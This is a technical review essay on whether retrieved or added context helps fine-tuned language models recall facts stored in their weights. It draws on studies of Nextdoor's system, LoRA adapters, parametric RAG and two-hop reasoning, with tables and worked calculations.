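In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the targeted shift raised recall from 48.2% to 99.3%, but random shifts also raised it to 72.2%. Some of the benefit in that model may come from any variation in the context state, just as varied biographies helped in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. If the context state changes while the model learns a fact, the model may learn to depend less on any one version of that state.

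### What this means for retrieved text

The statement-only model's recall depended heavily on the words closest to the answer. It recalled 94.8% of the capitals with "- Capital of X is" but none with "- Capital of X:". Ending the prompt in "is" did not guarantee high recall, which was only 2.2% with "For X, the capital is" and 35.9% with "The seat of government of X is". Across 15 request forms that shared at least one final token with the training statement, average recall rose from 2% with one shared token to 42% with two, 59% with three and 97% with four.

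Retrieved posts usually come before the question, so they don't change its last words. Jang and colleagues also put their unrelated 30-token passage before the question. Recall with the prompt "The capital of X:" was 2.4% without the passage and 1.1% with it, and recall with the list entry stayed at zero. If the final words are the problem, rewording the question in a familiar way may be more effective than adding text. Changing the list entry's colon to "is" worked almost as well as patching the context state.

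Chat models also place a marker right before the answer to open the assistant's turn. If this marker is the same in fine-tuning and in use, a system like Nextdoor's should avoid the most abrupt changes at the end of the prompt. The resident's wording still varies, and a search system that doesn't change the question or marker can't fix that wording directly.

Distant posts can still influence the context state, just as worked examples can produce task vectors at the last position despite their distance from it. A relevant passage, such as a list of other countries and their capitals, might move the state toward one that retrieves the fact. Jang and colleagues tested only an unrelated passage, so their result rules out a benefit from that filler but not from relevant text.

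The patches also don't show that a change in attention output alone would be enough to restore recall. The context state is the sum of the last token's own vector and everything that attention heads and MLP layers have added at that position. A patch replaces this whole sum, so it can't show how much of the restored recall depends on attention. Testing Nextdoor's explanation would require recording the change in attention outputs that relevant posts cause, adding only that change to a failing request, and checking whether the model produces the fact.

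### Stored facts in larger models

The gap between storage and recall also appears in much larger models, although the evidence mostly concerns facts from pretraining. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model usually supplied the answer when shown the original passage up to that point. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered each of four questions about it, two of them reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first.

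The different standards explain some of this gap, since a fact counts as encoded if it passes either of two tests, but counts as recalled only if it passes all four recall tests. Still, the models were worse at producing answers to reversed questions than to direct ones, but no worse at recognizing them in multiple-choice tests. *The Future of Facts* (2026) also separates recall from recognition and reports that they emerge at different points in training, in the same order across model families and sizes.

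Fine-tuning can make a model worse at producing facts it could produce before, even if it still stores them. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical multiple-choice questions. Its score on general trivia fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, but its ability to choose the right answers from a list barely changed in a matched test. The researchers then examined 300 questions that the model had answered correctly only before fine-tuning. In 77.3% of these cases, the new answer failed the exact-match test because it was too wordy or in the wrong format.

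A prompt with four examples recovered 90% of the 300 answers, probably in large part by showing the model how to phrase them. A test of whether context brings out stored facts should therefore accept a correct business name in any format.

### Which training makes a fact usable?

*From Style to Facts* (Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab, 2025) suggests that Nextdoor's choice of question-and-answer pairs was a good one. The researchers fine-tuned nearly 700 Gemini 1.5 models, varying the number and kind of facts, the format of the training text and the test. Question-and-answer pairs worked better than encyclopedia-style articles, even when the test was to fill a gap in such an article. In a separate experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on 259 real Wikipedia articles answered only 11% of questions about them correctly.

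A matching format generally helped, but no format made the facts easy to use in reasoning. Models that could answer a direct question often failed to use the same fact as a step in a longer problem, even after training on such problems. The tasks weren't too hard, because Zhao and colleagues included only those that a model could solve in all five attempts with the necessary information in the prompt. If a resident's request requires combining several local facts, putting those facts in the prompt will probably work better than relying on the weights.

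Accuracy also fell as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, even though the training text grew in proportion. Nextdoor's roughly 3,000 pairs are near the upper end of this range, so its model may have failed to learn some facts properly.

A model may also be able to use some facts better than others, even when it can state them equally well. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested this by teaching a model new facts that depended on old ones. For example, they gave every European place the label "crab", taught the model the label for Paris and other places, and asked for the label of Munich, which they had left out of the training. The model could answer correctly only by using what it already knew about Munich.

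Before fine-tuning, one study measured how easily a simple linear classifier could read the original answer, "Europe", from the internal vector for each place. Across 70 relations, this linear readability predicted how well the new labels generalized, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in 11 models. The models' ability to state the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. Controlling for linear readability lowered those correlations to between 0.40 and 0.58, while the correlations for readability were still 0.79 to 0.86 after controlling for the ability to state the facts.

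This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a fact was easier to extract when the classifier could identify it from the person's name alone. But Mehri and Schütze's result is a correlation, and it concerns new labels that follow a pattern the model already knows. The name of a San Mateo gardener follows no such pattern, so the model has to memorize it.

### When fine-tuning draws attention away from the subject

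Fine-tuning can also hide a fact by changing how the model divides its attention over the question. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, analyzed a one-layer transformer that receives a subject and a question type, such as a person's name and "occupation". If $\alpha$ is the share of attention on the subject, each possible answer $y$ gets the score

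$$\alpha\,s_y + (1-\alpha)\,p_y,$$

where $s_y$ is the support for the answer from the subject and $p_y$ is the support from the question type. They call the subject's support for the correct answer the fact's salience, and they prove that salience tends to grow with how often the fact appeared in pretraining.

Suppose one famous person and one obscure person are both painters. "Occupation" on its own supports "actor" with a strength of 1. The famous painter's name supports "painter" with a strength of 4, and the obscure painter's name supports it with a strength of 1.

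| | Famous painter: "painter" / "actor" | Obscure painter: "painter" / "actor" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of attention on the name | 2.4 / 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.4 |
| 30% of attention on the name | 1.2 / 0.7 | 0.3 / 0.7 |

With less attention on the name, the model gets the obscure painter wrong, even though the stored association hasn't changed.

Fine-tuning on little-known facts can cause this shift. Each training step moves attention toward whichever part of the question better supports the correct answer. If the training example is about an obscure actor, the word "occupation" may support "actor" more strongly than the person's name does, so the model learns to attend more to "occupation". This change affects every question about an occupation. Training on well-known facts has the opposite effect, because the name supports the answer more strongly.

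Ghosal and colleagues tested this on questions about countries, sports and occupations. They fine-tuned one model on well-known subjects and another on obscure ones. The answers in both training sets were USA, soccer and actor. On test questions with other answers, the model trained on well-known subjects scored 44.5% and the other scored 37.4%. In Llama-7B, training on well-known subjects also led to more attention on the subject. The difference in accuracy was larger for less popular test subjects, as the theory predicts.

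Added context can't correct this imbalance within the one-layer model. By the identity for attention outputs, context with weight λ changes each score to

$$(1-\lambda)\,[\alpha\,s_y + (1-\alpha)\,p_y] + \lambda\,c_y,$$

where $c_y$ is the context's own support for the answer. Filler that favors neither answer shrinks the gap between "painter" and "actor" but leaves "actor" ahead. To reverse the order, the context itself has to favor "painter". That would be help from the content of the added text, without any better use of the stored fact. In a deeper model, context could raise $\alpha$ in later layers, but Ghosal and colleagues didn't test this.

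Their experiments used facts that had appeared in pretraining, whereas many of Nextdoor's facts would have been new to the model. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied new facts using invented biographies and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They first taught the model facts about one group of people. Then they fine-tuned it on questions in which all the facts of one type, such as university majors, were about people it had never encountered. Its accuracy on the facts of that type it already knew was less than half that of a model fine-tuned only on familiar facts, and its attention to people's names also fell.

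*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports a smaller loss, about 15 percentage points, on known facts that were not in the training questions. There was no loss when the researchers trained on the same question format without the new facts, so learning the new facts caused it.

Dang and colleagues also penalized changes in the model's attention outputs during training. This greatly reduced the damage to known facts of the same type and to real-world facts, which is good evidence that attention outputs affect recall. But attention to names fell further on some tests, so the amount of attention on a name can't be the whole explanation. Ending the training with some familiar facts also worked well, and when these made up 20% of the training data, accuracy on the invented biographies came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts.

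The damage spread mainly through shared wording. When the researchers reworded the affected task but kept most of its words, accuracy fell by about 17 to 19 percentage points, whether or not the meaning stayed the same. With different words, it fell by only 6 or 7 points. If Nextdoor's model behaves similarly, asking in the style of the training questions should make the newly taught businesses easier to retrieve, but it is also most likely to make the model miss local facts it knew before fine-tuning.

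## What does retrieval add to a model that was fine-tuned on the same facts?

Retrieval usually improves a fine-tuned model's answers greatly. In most experiments, though, the retrieved text states the answer, so the model can copy it. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original one on the same text is more revealing. In this comparison, fine-tuning raises the score in some studies and lowers it in others. Where the score rises, part of the increase seems to come from better use of the text rather than from stored facts.

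### Nextdoor's training questions

Zeng and colleagues compared four versions of their system on 50 training questions and paraphrases of them. They scored the answers with ROUGE-1, which here measures how many words an answer shares with the training answer.

| Version | Training questions | Paraphrased questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Retrieval only | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.43 | 0.40 |
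| Both | 0.53 | 0.47 |

Retrieval added 0.10 to the fine-tuned model's score but did not change the original model's. If the retrieved posts had only supplied answers to copy, we might expect them to help both models, so these results seem to support the idea that context brings out facts learned in fine-tuning.

Another possible explanation is answer length. ROUGE-1 usually combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference has 20 words, a 20-word answer that shares 10 of them scores 0.5, while a 100-word answer that shares 15 scores 0.25. With retrieval, 68% of the original model's answers were longer than 100 words, compared with 2% of the fine-tuned model's. The original model could therefore have copied the right businesses and still scored badly. The fine-tuned model had learned to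 write short answers in the style of the references, so any matching words it copied from the posts raised its score more.

The posts probably contained many of the answers, too. The training answers came from recent, popular posts, and the search index held about 300,000 posts chosen in a similar way, so a training question could retrieve the post its answer came from. Because none of the four conditions withheld the answer, the experiment can't show whether the model recalled it or copied it.

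### Unseen questions

The researchers also asked 275 questions that weren't in the training set. They measured precision as the share of names in the answers, such as businesses and places, that matched an internal table of Nextdoor data. GPT-4 rated the relevance of each answer from 1 to 5.

| Version | Matched names per answer | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.18 | 0.55 | 4.71 |
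| Retrieval only | 2.83 | 0.31 | 3.03 |
| Fine-tuning only | 1.26 | 0.47 | 4.82 |
| Both | 2.57 | 0.49 | 4.21 |

Retrieval doubled the number of matched names in the fine-tuned model's answers, from 1.26 to 2.57. But the original model with retrieval matched even more names than the fine-tuned model did, and fine-tuning without retrieval added only 0.08, so nearly all the extra names came from the retrieved posts.

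Fine-tuning made the model more selective. Dividing the matches by the precision suggests that the original model listed about nine names per answer when it had posts, and the fine-tuned model about five. Relevance fell when the fine-tuned model received posts. Zeng and colleagues attribute this drop to longer answers and consider it an acceptable trade-off.

The strongest evidence for copying comes from a test that varied the training data while keeping retrieval on. A model trained only on question-and-answer pairs matched 1.53 names per answer. Adding the multiple-choice questions barely changed this (1.44), but adding the 1,500 examples of answering from a supplied post raised it to 2.57.

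With retrieval, the model trained only on questions and answers matched about half as many names as the original model did. If the posts had mainly helped the model recall what it had learned, they should have helped at this stage, before it practiced extracting answers. Training without posts in view apparently taught the model to make little use of them, and the 1,500 extraction examples largely reversed this. Those examples came from the posts behind the training questions, so they also repeated some of the facts, but that is unlikely to explain such a large improvement on questions outside the training set.

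Some of the model's mistakes also look like copying. When a user asked for brunch in Los Altos Hills, the fine-tuned model recommended real restaurants, but some were in neighboring towns. Zeng and colleagues traced the error to comments in the retrieved posts that mentioned those restaurants.

### What a combined gain can show

A system with both fine-tuning and retrieval can beat each one alone without any surfacing. Suppose fine-tuning alone answers 50% of questions correctly and retrieval alone answers 60%. If the two succeed independently, and the combined model gives the right answer whenever either source would have provided it, its accuracy is

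$$1 - (1-0.5)(1-0.6) = 80\%.$$

The retrieved text doesn't help the model recall facts here, because the text and the fine-tuned model each supply answers the other lacks. If they answer different questions correctly, their combined accuracy can be as high as the sum of their separate accuracies.

Fine-tuning can also change how well a model uses retrieved text. The model may learn to pick out the relevant sentence, give an answer of the expected length, or ignore the text. So if the combined system correctly answers a question that both single-source systems get wrong, that doesn't prove that the retrieved text brought out a fact learned in fine-tuning. This is another reason to use a control model that had the same kind of fine-tuning on *other* facts.

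Retrieved text may still bring out facts learned in fine-tuning even if the fine-tuned model does no better with retrieval than the original model does. When the text already answers nearly every question, better recall can correct few errors. In a four-way comparison (with and without fine-tuning, each with and without retrieval), the most informative number is usually the difference between retrieval with fine-tuning and retrieval without it, because it measures what fine-tuning adds when the model already has the text.

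### Training on articles and books

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, tested three models on facts they couldn't have seen in pretraining. They collected Wikipedia text about events in the United States between August and November 2023, and used GPT-4 to write 910 multiple-choice questions from it. They then trained the models on the text, with ten paraphrases of each passage, and tested them with and without retrieval.

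*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) used far more training text. It started from 265 articles and short books with 1.3 million tokens in total. GPT-4 listed the people, places and ideas in each one, then wrote 455 million tokens of new passages about how pairs and triples of them were related. Llama 3 8B was trained on these passages and then answered 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the originals. The table shows accuracy in both studies, where guessing would score 25%.

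| Model | Original | Fine-tuning only | Retrieval only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (Ovadia and colleagues) | 48.1% | 58.8% | 87.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 7B (Ovadia and colleagues) | 35.3% | 39.2% | 58.5% | 52.0% |
| Orca 2 7B (Ovadia and colleagues) | 45.6% | 56.6% | 87.6% | 82.6% |
| Llama 3 8B (*Synthetic continued pretraining*) | 39.5% | 56.2% | 60.4% | 62.6% |

In the news experiment, retrieval improved every fine-tuned model by between 13 and 26 percentage points, but all three models did better with retrieval if they had not been fine-tuned. The difference was greatest for Llama 2 fine-tuned without paraphrases, whose accuracy with retrieval fell from 58.5% to 32.6%. Each question came from one passage in the search collection, so the retrieved text usually contained the answer, and fine-tuning seems to have made the models worse at using it. The improvement from retrieval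 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the text brought out what the models had learned in fine-tuning.

On older school and college subjects, such as anatomy and prehistory, the results were more mixed. Across 30 comparisons, retrieval with fine-tuning beat retrieval alone 8 times, tied 5 times and lost 17 times. Ovadia and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes a model partly lose other abilities. They trained on plain text rather than on questions and answers, which may also have made the facts harder to use.

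The larger synthetic training set did produce a small gain when combined with retrieval. Training added 16.7 points without retrieval but only 2.3 with it, so the retrieved passages supplied most of what the training had taught. *Continually self-improving AI*, a 2026 text, restates this result as evidence that trained and retrieved knowledge complement each other.

That description is fair, but it doesn't explain where the last 2.3 points came from. The search had a recall of 99.6%, but this counts a search as successful if any of the eight retrieved passages comes from the right article, even if the passage with the answer is missing. The model may have filled such gaps from its weights, or it may have understood a passage better because it already knew the rest of the story. Llama 3 was clearly limited by how well it read, since GPT-4 scored 86.1% with the whole article in its prompt.

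### Documents stored as small weight updates

Parametric RAG allows a closer comparison, because it stores each document separately in the weights. Su, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each document. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

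$$W' = W + AB^\top .$$

A typical MLP matrix in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 × 14,336 entries, or about 59 million. $A$ and $B$, with two columns each, have fewer than 37,000 entries in total.

The researchers had the language model rewrite each document once and write three questions with answers about it. They then trained an adapter for each document on sequences containing the document, a question and its answer. When a user asks a question, the system finds the three most relevant documents, adds up their adapters and installs the result in the model's MLP layers. It can also put the documents in the prompt, so the same facts are available from both the weights and the context.

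On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, Llama 3 8B scored 22.8 with text in the prompt, 35.6 with adapters and 45.6 with both. These are F1 scores, another measure of word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 100. Using both was usually best, but on 2WikiMultihopQA, a similar set, a small Qwen model scored 30.3 with adapters alone and 26.3 with both.

F1 has the same weakness as Nextdoor's score. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Tang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example question about what a singer fractured in an accident. The answer "her nose" scores 100, but "her nose, as she fractured it and lost some teeth" scores 33. Adapters tend to produce short answers, which raises their F1 scores whether or not they store any facts.

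Su and colleagues also found that practice at answering questions made a large difference. They first trained an adapter on 600 questions from the training sets of the same benchmarks, then used it as the starting point for every document's adapter. On HotpotQA, this raised Llama 3 8B's score without text in the prompt from 35.6 to 45.0, almost as large a gain as adding the text produced. The improvement probably comes mostly from practice with this kind of question rather than from more facts about the documents.

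#### A test with recent news

Tang and colleagues ran a fairer test. They had a language model judge whether each answer was correct, rather than measuring word overlap. They generated 600 questions from 300 news articles from 2025, which were too recent to be in their models' original training data. The models received the right passages directly, so search errors could not affect the results. The table also includes adapters that a second network generated from each passage in one step, without training on that passage.

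| Help given | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 7.2% | 15.8% |
| Trained adapters | 13.5% | 9.2% | 20.3% |
| Generated adapters | 9.2% | 6.0% | – |
| Text | 64.2% | 64.0% | 69.8% |
| Text and trained adapters | 71.2% | 70.3% | 77.2% |
| Text and generated adapters | 66.3% | 69.5% | – |

Trained adapters added more points with the text than without it. For the smaller Qwen model, they added 6.3 points with the text and 2.0 without it. We would expect this pattern if the text helped the model use what the adapters stored.

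However, if the trained adapters and the text helped independently, that would account for most of the result. By the calculation above, the two together should reach 69.0%, 67.3% and 76.0% on the three models. The actual scores were only 1 to 3 points higher, and slightly less overlap between their successes than the calculation assumes would explain the difference.

The generated adapters give a stronger reason for doubt. Used alone, they slightly reduced the smaller Qwen model's accuracy, but with the text present they added 5.5 points, compared with 6.3 for trained adapters. Tang and colleagues found that adapters generated from passages in the same article were no more alike than those from unrelated articles, so they seem to contain little information about any particular document. *Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Latent Routing of LoRA Adapters*, another 2025 study,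 also found generated adapters less effective than trained ones. If an adapter without usable facts improves answers from text, it must be changing how the model uses the text. On the Llama model, though, generated adapters added only 2.2 points, compared with 7.0 for trained adapters, so this doesn't explain the full gain.

#### A general adapter as a control

Tang and colleagues then trained a single adapter on 400 examples from across the training data to give the model general practice at answering questions. They compared this adapter with the document adapters on two sets of multi-step questions, again with the right passages in the prompt.

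| Questions and model | Text only | Text and general adapter | Text and document adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA, Llama 3.2 1B | 39.3% | 45.7% | 46.0% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.3% | 47.3% | 40.0% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 57.0% | 54.3% | 64.0% |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.2 1B | 63.7% | 63.7% | 69.3% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.7% | 63.0% | 67.0% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 67.3% | 73.0% | 80.7% |

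They conclude that the gains come mainly from knowledge of the documents. This holds best for the largest model, where the document adapters beat the general one by 8 to 10 points. But on 2WikiMultihopQA, the general adapter nearly matched the document adapters on the Llama model and clearly beat them on the smaller Qwen model. The share of the gain that comes from the documents seems to vary with the model and the questions.

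Another experiment suggests that adapters provide a general benefit, apart from the facts they store. The researchers replaced all the retrieved passages with random ones and used adapters trained on those same random passages. Neither the text nor the adapters contained anything relevant, but the combination did better than text alone. The adapters may have made the models less easily distracted by irrelevant text.

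Even a clear advantage for document adapters would not show whether an adapter had stored the answer or had become better at locating it when the same passage appears in the prompt. Each adapter was trained on sequences in which the document came before the question, so its training included finding answers in that document. Tang and colleagues measured how much each MLP layer changed the model's predictions, and found that document adapters increased this change, mostly in the later layers. We would expect this if the MLP layers were recalling facts, but they could also be helping the model choose among words that attention had copied from the text.

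#### Longer documents

The results are less consistent for whole stories and articles. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (Back, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on two sets of questions about long documents, NarrativeQA (short written answers) and QuALITY (multiple choice). The table shows results for the two larger models, with one adapter per document and the full text in the prompt.

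| Questions and model | Neither | Adapter | Full text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 13.1 | 27.1 | 33.8 | 35.4 |
| NarrativeQA, Qwen3 8B | 16.4 | 25.8 | 35.2 | 32.3 |
| QuALITY, Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0 | 42.4 | 70.2 | 64.1 |
| QuALITY, Qwen3 8B | 26.1 | 44.1 | 72.9 | 67.5 |

The adapters had stored something useful, since they raised every score when the text was absent. With the text present, they lowered three of the four scores. Both smaller models improved on NarrativeQA and one improved on QuALITY, so the adapters and full text together beat the full text alone in four of eight cases.

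Back and colleagues also split each document into chunks and trained a separate adapter for each. With the full text in context, adding the single most relevant adapter made the model do worse than with the text alone in seven of eight cases. When they instead added a merger of the three most relevant adapters, the model did better than with the text alone in seven of eight. They argue that merging gives the model a more complete memory of the document. Merging may also favor general skills over particular facts, because their method discards small weight changes and changes that conflict across adapters.

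### Training with or without the document in view

*Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed documents from the context step by step and measured when an adapter began to help. The experiments used adapters trained for Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 996 questions about 20 NarrativeQA stories and 20 long patient records.

Zuo and colleagues first compared ways of training the adapters. When no document was in the prompt, adapters trained only on questions and answers scored between 0.19 and 0.26 on ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Adapters trained with the source passage in the prompt scored only 0.11 to 0.13. Training on the plain text did little better than no adapter. They explain that a model can answer from the passage when it is there, so training puts less pressure on the adapter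 to store the fact.

This suggests a trade-off in training a model for use with retrieval. Examples with posts in the context teach the model to use posts, as Nextdoor's 1,500 examples did, but they may do less to store facts than examples without posts. Nextdoor used both kinds, with far more examples without posts. The more a system's training relies on examples with the answer in the context, the more likely a later gain from retrieval reflects better copying.

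### Removing the document step by step

When a model reads a document, it stores each token's keys and values so that later tokens can attend to them. Zuo and colleagues deleted a growing share of these, keeping those that a scoring method rated most important. They then compared the model's answers with and without the adapter trained on questions and answers.

When most of the document remained, the adapter made little difference on NarrativeQA and sometimes lowered the score. It helped somewhat more on the patient records. With the whole document removed, the adapter added about 13 ROUGE-L points (on a scale from 0 to 100) on NarrativeQA and 15 to 21 on the patient records. When 1% of the document remained (roughly 110 to 160 tokens), it added about half as much as with no document.

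The adapter's advantage was largest with no document present. If a fragment of the document had helped the model recall the rest from its weights, the advantage could have been largest with the fragment present. This is evidence against a strong effect of this kind, but it isn't decisive, because the fragment also helped the model without the adapter.

Part of the decline also came from the adapter's effect on reading. The model usually did better when it read the document without the adapter and used the adapter only while answering. Used this way, the adapter added about 7 to 11 points on NarrativeQA and 13 to 17 points on the patient records when 99% to 99.5% of the document was removed. These gains are closer to its advantage with no document. An adapter that stores facts well can evidently make the model worse at encoding the text that contains them.

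Even the smallest fragments in this experiment may have contained the answer. The scoring method chose which tokens to keep without regard to the question, so it could have kept a name or date that answered it. The model also read the whole document before the deletion, so the remaining keys and values in deeper layers could contain information from the deleted tokens. Deleting most of a document's tokens is therefore different from giving the model a text that never stated the answer.

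## Can context that does not state the answer bring out a fine-tuned fact?

Context that does not state the answer can bring out a fine-tuned fact when the model writes that context itself. Fine-tuned models that fail to combine two newly learned facts in one step usually succeed if they first write one of them down. The evidence about retrieved text is much weaker. The closest experiment shows that models can add a stored fact to an incomplete text, but it can't show whether the text made that fact easier to recall.

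### Half of the answer in the text

In *Evaluating the External and Parametric Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at Huawei split facts about mobile phones between the weights and the prompt. They trained ChatGLM3-6B and Qwen-7B on 800 paragraphs from product introductions for older phones, and kept 900 from those for newer phones as external text. A language model then wrote questions for four scenarios.

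| What the text in the prompt provides | What the model has to do | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | Read it from the text | 60 |
| Part of the answer | Recall the rest from its weights | 140 |
| Nothing useful | Recall the whole answer | 60 |
| Nothing useful, and the weights lack the answer too | Decline to answer | 40 |

The prompts also contained distractors, which described the same feature of a different phone or a different feature of the same phone. In the partial scenario, a question might ask for the battery sizes of two phones when the text covers only the newer one, so the model would have to recall the battery size of the older one.

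To help the models retain the older paragraphs, the researchers had GPT-4 paraphrase them and write eight question-and-answer pairs about each. They then asked the 60 questions from the third scenario without adding any other text to the prompt. Training had raised accuracy from 13.3% to 38.3% for ChatGLM and from 15.0% to 43.3% for Qwen. The models still missed most of the questions, so context could raise accuracy further if the weights stored answers that the models could not produce without it.

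Next, Zhang and colleagues trained the models on 630 example questions from the four scenarios, with text in the prompt. The table compares models that had only this training with models that had also learned the older paragraphs.

| Model and measure | Partial text, practice only | Partial text, practice and phone facts | Useless text, practice only | Useless text, practice and phone facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
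| ChatGLM, accurate | 52.1% | 53.6% | 16.7% | 35.0% |
| ChatGLM, complete | 7.1% | 20.0% | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| Qwen, accurate | 49.3% | 57.1% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen, complete | 10.0% | 22.1% | 3.3% | 20.0% |

An answer counts as accurate if everything in it agrees with the source paragraphs, and as complete if it contains everything in the reference answer. A model given partial text can be accurate by repeating the half it was given. This probably explains why accuracy was already around 50% without the phone facts and rose so little with them.

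Complete answers are better evidence of recall. ChatGLM's complete answers rose from 10 to 28 out of 140 questions, and Qwen's rose from 14 to 31, so both models could sometimes add a stored fact to what they had read. Some of this gain may come from a better general understanding of phones. Training on the older paragraphs also made the models decline more of the unanswerable questions, up to 40% from 30.0% and 27.5%, although it taught them nothing about the answers.

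#### Did the text make recall easier?

The measure of surfacing, $S$, gives a rough answer if we treat the partial text as related context and the useless text as unrelated context. Using complete answers, it comes to

$$\text{ChatGLM}: (20.0-16.7)-(7.1-3.3) = -0.5, \qquad \text{Qwen}: (22.1-20.0)-(10.0-3.3) = -4.6.$$

Learning the phone facts therefore added about as many complete answers with useless text as with partial text, so there is no sign that partial text helped the model recall those facts. But the test is weak, because the two scenarios used different questions and a complete answer in the partial scenario requires the model to read the text correctly as well as recall the rest. Reading errors could hide some help with recall.

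From case studies of the partial scenario, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the models retrieved the necessary stored knowledge about 60% of the time. This is higher than the 38% and 43% the models scored without text, but again the questions were different.

Supplying the missing half as text worked far better. When ChatGLM had only the question practice but received all the evidence along with the distractors, its accuracy in the partial scenario was 72.1%, and 42.1% of its answers were complete. The gap between this 42.1% and the trained model's 20.0% includes both facts that the trained model never retained and facts that it retained but couldn't recall.

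Some of the distractors described other features of the phone in question but omitted the answer. ChatGLM answered 35.0% of these 60 questions correctly, two fewer than without text, and Qwen answered 33.3%, six fewer. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the distractors. But the models tested without text hadn't yet had the question practice, so the difference in training could also be responsible. The researchers also chose the distractors to make the task harder, and a more helpful passage might have a different effect.

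The researchers did not compare the same model's answers to the same question with and without related text that omits the stored fact. For example, they could ask for an older phone's battery size with no added text, then with a paragraph about its screen and camera, then with an equally long paragraph about something else. They already had the trained models and paragraphs they needed.

### Questions that join two facts

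Two-hop questions can also test this. Answering "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" requires two facts, that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. If the prompt states the marriage and the weights hold the birthplace, the context is clearly relevant but doesn't contain the answer.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested several similar arrangements. They invented 693 chains like the one about Russ and fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on both facts in each chain. For 450 of the chains, training also included the two-hop question, to teach the models to combine facts. They used the other 243 chains for testing.

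When the models had to answer the test questions immediately, they did no better than chance, although they could state each fact separately. In the two models whose probabilities the researchers could measure, correct answers were about as improbable as random answers from the test set. The models did better when the two facts had appeared together or when one came from pretraining.

| Where the two facts were | Result without written reasoning |
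|---|---|
| Both fine-tuned, in separate documents | Chance |
| Both fine-tuned, in the same document | Above chance |
| Both in the prompt, among ten other chains | Above chance |
| First fine-tuned, second from pretraining | About 20% correct |

The last row comes from 17 sets of facts that linked fictional people to real things. For example, Llama 3 8B Instruct learned a fictional person's favorite programming language and then had to name the language's creator. It stated the fine-tuned facts correctly more than 99% of the time and the pretrained facts about 65% of the time. It would have scored around 64% if it had combined the two facts whenever it could state both, so it failed in most of those cases.

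#### Why the models fail to combine facts

The model may fail because the layers that hold Hay's birthplace come before those that hold Russ's marriage, so it identifies Hay too late to look up the city. To test this, Balesni and colleagues trained the marriages into the early layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct and the birthplaces into later ones, but the model still failed. Rewarding the model for representing the spouse internally while it processed the question didn't help either.

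They suggest that the model learns to output "Hay" from training on the marriage, and separately learns to use "Hay" as an input from training on the birthplace. In terms of the toy memory, the value from the first lookup may not match the key for the second.

If this is right, stating the marriage in the prompt could help. "Hay" would then appear in the prompt as a token, and the early layers could add stored information about Hay to its vector, as they do for the subject of an ordinary factual question. Attention could then carry that information to the end of the prompt. This is a prediction, because Balesni and colleagues didn't test a fine-tuned fact together with one in the prompt.

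#### Writing down the first fact

All four models did well on the same questions when they could reason in writing first. A typical answer was "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing." Neither the question nor the model's own text states the city before the final word, so the model must get it from its weights. The same fine-tuned model couldn't produce the city without the written reasoning. This is good evidence that context can bring out a fine-tuned fact.

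However, the written step helps in a way that retrieved text may not. It turns a difficult question into one the model was trained on, and it puts the wording of the training sentence, "Hay was born in", right before the answer. Jang and colleagues found that recall can depend heavily on those last few words. A retrieved post comes before the question, so it could state the marriage but couldn't put the training wording right before the answer. If the model can write before it answers, it might take the marriage from the post and then complete the training sentence itself.

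#### Two-hop questions about pretrained facts

Studies of pretrained facts also suggest that models have difficulty combining what they remember with text in the prompt. *Masking in Multi-hop QA* (2025) removed the first fact from the prompt when the model already knew it. Accuracy on two-hop questions fell in most settings, but it generally rose on questions that needed more steps.

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) compared how well models use facts in the prompt and facts in memory. They asked questions that chain real facts, such as "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" They switched off the models' reasoning and, for the memory test, kept only questions for which the model knew every fact. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered all the two-hop (two-fact) questions when the facts were in the prompt, but only 37% to 64% from memory.

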